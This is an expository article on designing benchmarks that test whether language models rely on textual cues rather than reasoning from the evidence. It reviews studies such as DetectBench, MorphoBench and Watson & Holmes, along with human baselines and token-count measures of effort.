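DetectBench, a benchmark of detective puzzles that Gu and colleagues released in 2024, has a Hard set and a Distract set, but these don't show how the two kinds of difficulty compare. For the Hard set, they chose 100 puzzles with the longest texts, 100 with the most pieces of evidence and 100 with the most reasoning steps. For the Distract set, they picked 300 puzzles at random, expanded them by hand with names, clothing and settings, and then added unrelated Wikipedia articles.

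| Set | Tokens | Pieces of evidence | Reasoning steps | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 180 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 56.5 |
| Hard | 261 | 7.8 | 13.8 | 29.6 |
| Distract | 10,779 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 36.3 |

*Averages per puzzle, and the percentage GPT-4 Turbo answered correctly in January 2024 with a plain prompt.*

The last column does not show that complexity makes puzzles harder than distraction does, because the Hard set contains different puzzles, with almost twice as much evidence to combine. The Distract set needs about as much evidence and reasoning as ordinary puzzles, so its 20-point fall is a rough estimate of the effect of the added material. That estimate combines the effects of irrelevance and length, since the texts became about 60 times longer. Neither set had cues removed, and no puzzles were both complex and padded, so the results cannot show whether complexity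 and padding interact.

People answered 74.1 percent of the ordinary puzzles correctly and 71.8 percent of the Hard ones, so the selected puzzles were barely harder for them. There is no human score for the Distract set. GPT-4 clearly had trouble finding the evidence in the padded texts. The evidence it quoted scored 11.6 out of 100 for how closely it matched the annotated evidence on the Distract set, compared with 31.4 on the Hard set and 44.4 on ordinary puzzles.

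*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, uses the two methods on different types of puzzle. It makes Sudoku harder by reducing the given digits from 41 to 33, and makes questions about tables harder by adding up to 11 irrelevant columns. Any comparison of the methods would therefore also reflect the differences between Sudoku and table questions. The removed digits are information the solver has to work out, rather than redundant hints, even if the puzzle still has only one solution.

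### One scale for help and hindrance

MorphoBench takes the opposite approach and puts helpful and harmful changes on a single scale. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MORPHOBENCH*, define the effect of adding a hint to a question *Q*, which turns it into *Q*′, as

Δ*I* = K(*A* | *Q*′) − K(*A* | *Q*)

*K*(*A* | *Q*) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the answer *A* given the question *Q*. They call a hint helpful or redundant if Δ*I* is zero or negative, and misleading or irrelevant if Δ*I* is positive.

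This definition doesn't measure what it needs to, because it counts only the program's length and not its running time. When the answer is short, a very short program can print it without any reasoning, however hard the question is. An irrelevant sentence at the end of a question barely changes the length, since the program only has to delete the sentence before starting. Distractors therefore score close to zero, and so do redundant clues, although distractors make a question harder for many models and redundant clues make it easier. The definition also covers only additions, not removed words.

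The benchmark uses two kinds of edit that resemble those in a two-by-two design. One makes important wording vaguer. In a question that shows a picture of light from a chemical element, "these spectral lines" becomes "the emission pattern shown". The other keeps the original wording but adds hints, including advice to look for an element in the same group as calcium. This advice directs the solver towards particular answers, so it isn't a distractor. It helps if the answer is in that group and contradicts the picture otherwise.

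Added hints lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 45.3 to 37.7 percent, and vaguer wording lowered it from 49.0 to 43.3 percent. The starting scores differ because the researchers added hints to all 1,307 questions but made the wording vaguer only in the 476 that include images. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the hints have more influence. Five of the seven models did lose more accuracy from the hints, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 lost more from the vaguer wording. The different question sets could explain either pattern. Adding the hints to the same 476 questions, with both the original and the vaguer wording, would test all four combinations of hints and wording on the same questions.

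## What a fall in accuracy shows about reasoning

When a model's score falls after a designer removes the cues, it is tempting to conclude that the model had been relying on them. The argument has four steps:

1. The edit keeps the correct answer and the evidence for it.
2. A system that reasons from the evidence would do equally well on both versions.
3. The model does worse on the edited version.
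4. So the model had been relying on the cues instead of reasoning from the evidence.

The designer may have removed evidence without noticing. People can reason, yet they often do worse or take longer when a text gives them less help. Even if the first three steps are true, something other than reliance on cues may have lowered the score.

### When the edit removes a stated fact

Psychologists who study reading distinguish what a text states from what a reader has to infer. A bridging inference connects two statements, while an elaborative inference adds a likely detail to one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) tested both with short stories. In the explicit version of one story, a swimmer called Sharon cuts her foot on a piece of glass. In the bridging version, she steps on the glass and calls desperately for help. In the elaborative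 version, she steps on the glass, and the next sentence is about a watch she had been looking for. The question is always whether she cut her foot.

They ran 24 such items 1,000 times each on the ChatGPT of January 2023 and on Vicuna, a small open model.

| Version | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Cut stated | 95 | 79 |
| Bridging inference | 51 | 25 |
| Elaborative inference | 26 | 20 |

*Percentage of "yes" answers.*

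If "yes" is counted as correct throughout, ChatGPT's accuracy drops by 44 points when the text no longer says that Sharon cut her foot. This drop doesn't show that ChatGPT relies on cues, because the edit removes evidence for the answer. Without that statement, a cut is only likely, since Sharon could have called for help for another reason, and a cautious reader might fairly answer no.

Comparing the two versions that don't state the cut is more informative. Both mention the glass, but ChatGPT said yes about twice as often when Sharon called for help, so it was responding to evidence of an injury as well as to the word "glass". Vicuna's two rates hardly differed. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment shows why a designer should ask people how certain they are of the answer in each version before interpreting a model's fall in accuracy.

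### People also do worse with less help

The second step assumes that good reasoning doesn't depend on how much help a text gives, which is often false for people. For instance, removing "because" can slow readers down even if they still understand the text.

In *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-Guided Interventions*, Hong, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) edited five school maths problems in 44 ways, and three undergraduates solved the results on paper without calculators. The students got 97.7 percent right but took 74 percent longer on average than on the original problems. The models got 41.2 percent right on average.

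| Edit | Students correct | Models correct | Change in students' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful details added | 100% | 70% | −50% |
| Plan for the solution added | 100% | 76% | −50% |
| Order changed | 100% | 52% | 0 |
| Misinformation added | 100% | 68% | +50% |
| Contradiction added | 100% | 8% | +50% |

The students took half as long with helpful details and 50 percent longer with misinformation, but their accuracy stayed at 100 percent. Measuring only accuracy would have missed both effects.

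Hong and colleagues argue that extra difficulty explains little of the models' losses, because the models also lost more than 30 points on edited problems that needed no more steps than the originals. But the students took 39 percent longer on those edited problems, so the problems were harder in some way the number of steps doesn't capture. Many edits also changed the task, so the original and edited versions are not matched. To solve a problem with a contradiction, for example, the student or model has to notice that the facts conflict.

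The study is also small. Each student score in the table represents at most 15 answers, from three students on five problems. The models' scores on the edited maths problems ranged from 21.3 percent for MetaMath-70B to 86.7 percent for o1-preview. The students were about 11 points ahead of the best model, compared with 56 points ahead of the models' average.

Human scores also depend on how people take the test. In a 2024 study by Dentella and colleagues, people answered 90 percent of certain short puzzles correctly, and language models did worse. In a typical puzzle, the reader is told that Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, then asked whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer is no. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) tested 120 people on the same puzzles. Those who could look back at the statements scored 85.2 percent, and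 those who couldn't scored 73.0 percent. GPT-4 scored 81 percent, between the two groups. OpenAI's later o1 model got every puzzle right.

Goldberg and colleagues consider the test without rereading more natural, because people mostly reread when they haven't understood. For a test of reasoning, allowing rereading seems fairer to people, since a model can use the whole text while it answers. Testing people on both matched versions under the same conditions matters most, because losing a repeated clue probably lowers their accuracy more when they can't look back.

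A designer can then replace the assumption that a good reasoner loses nothing with a measurement:

excess loss = (model's full score − model's cue-reduced score) − (people's full score − people's cue-reduced score)

If a model's accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent and people's falls from 95 to 85, the model loses 20 points and people lose 10, so the model's excess loss is 10 points. Reasoning models had an excess loss of only 0.1 points on the respelled puzzles that Khouja and colleagues also gave to people.

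If people get everything right, their accuracy can't show how much the cues helped them, so the designer should also record how long they take. People may also rely on the same cues as the model, so an excess loss of zero would show that the model and the people were equally affected, but not that either had reasoned from the evidence.

### A wrong answer can hide a right inference

A designer's edit can lower scores by making a question ambiguous, so a lower score doesn't always mean worse reasoning. In 40 percent of the puzzles that Goldberg and colleagues examined, the question was about an action people usually return, such as kissing, hugging or greeting. If Mary kissed Alice, Alice may well have kissed her back, so "yes" is a reasonable guess even though the expected answer is "no". People made more errors on these puzzles, and so did the weakest models, Bard and Gemini.

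Marking errors can also lower accuracy. Goldberg and colleagues re-marked the models' free-text answers from the earlier study and judged that the study had marked 25 percent of them too harshly or wrongly. They also found that Llama-2-70B gave the expected answer a higher probability than the alternative on every puzzle, although it had done far worse when it had to state its answer. Ding and Zhang found a similar gap between models' hidden states and their yes/no answers. The journal version of the puzzle study, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026), suggests that apparent failures may come from the design and marking of tests instead of the models.

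To catch such errors, a designer can ask each version in two formats and have a person mark a sample of the answers.

### An aid to reasoning or a substitute for it

If the evidence is intact, people do equally well on both versions, and the marking is sound, the model's fall in accuracy still has at least two possible explanations. One is cue reliance, where the model uses the cue as a substitute for the evidence, for example by guessing the answer because "weed killer" appears near "fern". Another is that the cue helped the model use the evidence. A second mention of the weed killer, for instance, could help the model keep track of what was in the can.

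In the second case, the model can reason from the evidence, but its capacity is limited, so it becomes unreliable when it has to keep track of too much without help. Limited capacity can also lower scores when nobody has removed a cue, and may be one reason most models did badly on CogniLoad puzzles with 250 statements.

Distractibility is another, separate weakness. Adding distractors leaves the cues in the text, so missing cues can't explain the fall in accuracy. A model that subtracts the seeded rolls in the problem about Nadia's bags is using an irrelevant fact. Training on texts with irrelevant facts might correct that mistake without stopping a model from guessing from the word "so" and ignoring the facts that matter.

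### Texts that keep the familiar words

A cue-only text helps to distinguish these weaknesses. It keeps the familiar words but not the relation they usually signal:

*Mara puts a can that had held weed killer in the shed. She waters the fern from a clean jug, so the soil is damp. That night a hard frost comes in through the open window, and the fern dies.*

In this story, the frost killed the fern. A model that answers that the weed killer did is relying on the story's wording instead of its events. The story still has a clear correct answer, unlike some of the CLadder questions from which Clarke and colleagues deleted evidence.

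Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, published in September 2026, used such texts to study a model's internals. They looked for features, which are patterns in a model's hidden states that respond to a particular concept, in Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They wanted features that detect five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, which means revising a plan after meeting an obstacle. They tested each feature on three sets of passages:

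- **Native** passages contain the reasoning and often the words that usually go with it, such as "wait".
- **Cue-free** passages contain the same kind of reasoning without those words.
- **Cue-only** passages contain the words without the reasoning, as in "Please wait by the entrance."

The features came from sparse autoencoders, small networks that split hidden states into separate patterns. Two of the autoencoders were trained on one token at a time, and their backtracking features detected less than 5 percent of the cue-free passages. Another, trained on averages over longer stretches of text, had a feature that detected 66 percent. On the native passages, however, one of the single-token autoencoders had the best results across the five kinds of reasoning. Without the cue-free passages, features that depend on familiar words would have looked the most successful.

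Wang and colleagues combine the two controls in one score:

score = (share of cue-free passages detected + share of cue-only passages rejected) / 2

A perfect detector of reasoning scores 1, and a detector that responds only to cue words scores 0. A detector that always responds or never responds scores 0.5. Both controls are necessary because a detector that never responds would still reject every cue-only passage.

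The design has two weaknesses as a test of cues. A language model wrote the controls afresh with different sentences and events, so some of the three passages in a set may be harder for reasons unrelated to the cues. The researchers also chose which words to remove or keep partly by looking at what the single-token features responded to, which biases the comparison in favor of their rival. Still, a designer who wants to test one model has good reason to target the words that affect it. The experiment measured only features, so it doesn't show whether Qwen would answer questions about these passages correctly.

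A designer could add cue-only texts to the four versions of an item. Three models might then produce these invented scores:

| Model | Full | Cue-reduced | Distractor-added | Cue-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 55 | 88 | 20 |
| B | 90 | 88 | 60 | 65 |
| C | 90 | 70 | 72 | 86 |

*Percentage of correct answers.*

Model A probably relies on cues, because it does badly without them and follows them when they mislead. Model B is distractible. It hardly needs the cues, but it also loses points on cue-only texts, where the weed killer is a tempting irrelevant fact. Limited capacity best explains model C, which does worse with less help or more text but is rarely misled by familiar words. Real models may well show a mixture of these patterns.

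### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

In the study by Hong and colleagues, an edit affected how long students took but not their accuracy. For a model that reasons before answering, the nearest equivalent of time taken is the number of tokens it writes before its answer. If a model still answers correctly without the cues but writes twice as many tokens, the cues were probably reducing the amount of reasoning it needed.

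Token counts do have some connection with human effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, September 2026) compared eight models with 120 people on 160 items. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for facts that don't prove it, as a reader does with the fern. Each item gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between.

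People took longer over longer items, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing their times with the models' token counts. The remaining correlation ranged from 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, the only model not trained to reason before answering, to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. Even at 0.55, token counts explain only about 30 percent of the remaining differences in human time. Averaging 25 runs with some randomness, instead of using a single run without it, raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55, so one run per item is a noisy measure.

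People also did worse on the items that models got wrong. They scored 82.5 percent on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8 percent on those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning rather than recalling memorised answers. But with two choices per item, 47.8 percent is no better than guessing. Some of these items may be ambiguous or have the wrong reference answer, which could explain the shared errors without a shared way of thinking. The test items are also public, and Arthur acknowledges that the models may have seen some of them in training.

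Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe a dispute about what token counts measure. It began in 2025, when de Varda and colleagues reported that the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning closely tracked human response times. Critics replied that models write long reasoning even for 2 + 2, that the written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind the answer, and that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism.

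Hu and Wang ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of task, and found that the length of the models' reasoning matched human times nearly equally well at every setting. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. However, the effort setting barely changed the length of the reasoning on most tasks, so the experiment could hardly have shown an effect on the match. Their arithmetic comparisons are more useful to a test designer. In 47 of 48 comparisons between easier and harder sums, such as sums of two numbers and of three, the models wrote more for the harder kind.

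Extra tokens don't always reflect useful work. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that discouraging a small version of DeepSeek-R1 from writing words such as "wait" and "hmm" shortened its answers by about 1,000 tokens with very little loss of accuracy. A change in the text can also lead a model to write more without making the task harder. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when one option was already selected by default, perhaps because the model did extra reasoning to evaluate the default.

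These problems matter less when a designer compares the same model on matched versions, averages several runs of each, and looks separately at the items the model got right in both versions. Removing cues usually shortens the text, so people should need less time to read it. If the shorter version nevertheless takes both people and models more effort, the cues were probably helping them to reason.

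### When accuracy does not fall

A model can score the same on both versions without reasoning from the evidence. It may never have used the deleted cue, just as BERT made little use of "because". It may also be using other cues, such as the familiar names that Yu and Zhou replaced in *Caliper*. If the model can guess the cause from either the word "so" or the order of events, deleting only one of them will not lower its score.

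A model that saw a published item in training may also recall the answer, even when the text has been edited. The designer can check for this by using new items or by asking the question without the text. A cue-only version is a stronger check because its correct answer is different, so a model that recalls the old answer will get it wrong.

The test may also be too small to detect a fall. Suppose a model answers both versions of 200 items, and after the edit it misses 10 that it had answered correctly but correctly answers 10 that it had missed. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a gain of about 4. Doubling the number of items would narrow this interval by only about 30 percent.

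The case that a model is reasoning is stronger if it does well on questions with fewer cues, gives the new correct answer when the evidence changes, and resists misleading cues. Even then, the results support that conclusion only for the kinds of cue and question that the designer tested.

### Conclusions about models need dates

A conclusion about cue reliance applies to the model that took the test, and the next model may behave very differently. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapted a detective board game to measure how quickly models were improving. The solver reads an introduction, then visits about 15 locations, each with its own text, and answers the same questions about the case after each visit. The test has 37 questions across 11 cases, which average 2,900 words each. The game's publisher doesn't release the texts online, so the models had probably not seen them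 in training.

Each answer received 0 to 3 points, and solving a case earlier or more fully raised the overall score. Five university students averaged 1.43. GPT-4o (2024) scored 1.10, GPT-4.1 (2025) scored 1.45, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 2.10. Over nine months of 2025, the best models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5 percent. About half of the improvement was gradual, and the rest came when reasoning models arrived.

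The ranking is rough because there were only five students. Leelawat and Griffin estimate that GPT-5 did better than 98 percent of people would, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 86 to 100 percent. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did worse relative to the students on longer cases, which is consistent with limited capacity, although longer cases may also be more complicated.

The test doesn't show how much the models relied on cues. GPT-5 was already ahead of the average student after the introduction, before it had visited any location. It may have been good at reasoning from little evidence, or it may have known how detective stories usually turn out. Its early lead was larger on questions rated as needing more induction (here meaning generalising from earlier examples), but this fits both explanations, and the ratings came from a version of GPT-5. Cases in which the usual suspect is innocent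 would help to tell the two explanations apart.

Models improve quickly, so any claim about cue reliance should include the exact model and test date. For example, GPT-4o had difficulty with stories told backwards, but GPT-5 Thinking did not. When a new model comes out, an evaluator should rerun the original items as well as the edited ones. A higher score on the edited items doesn't by itself show that the new model depends less on cues, because its score on the originals may have risen just as much.
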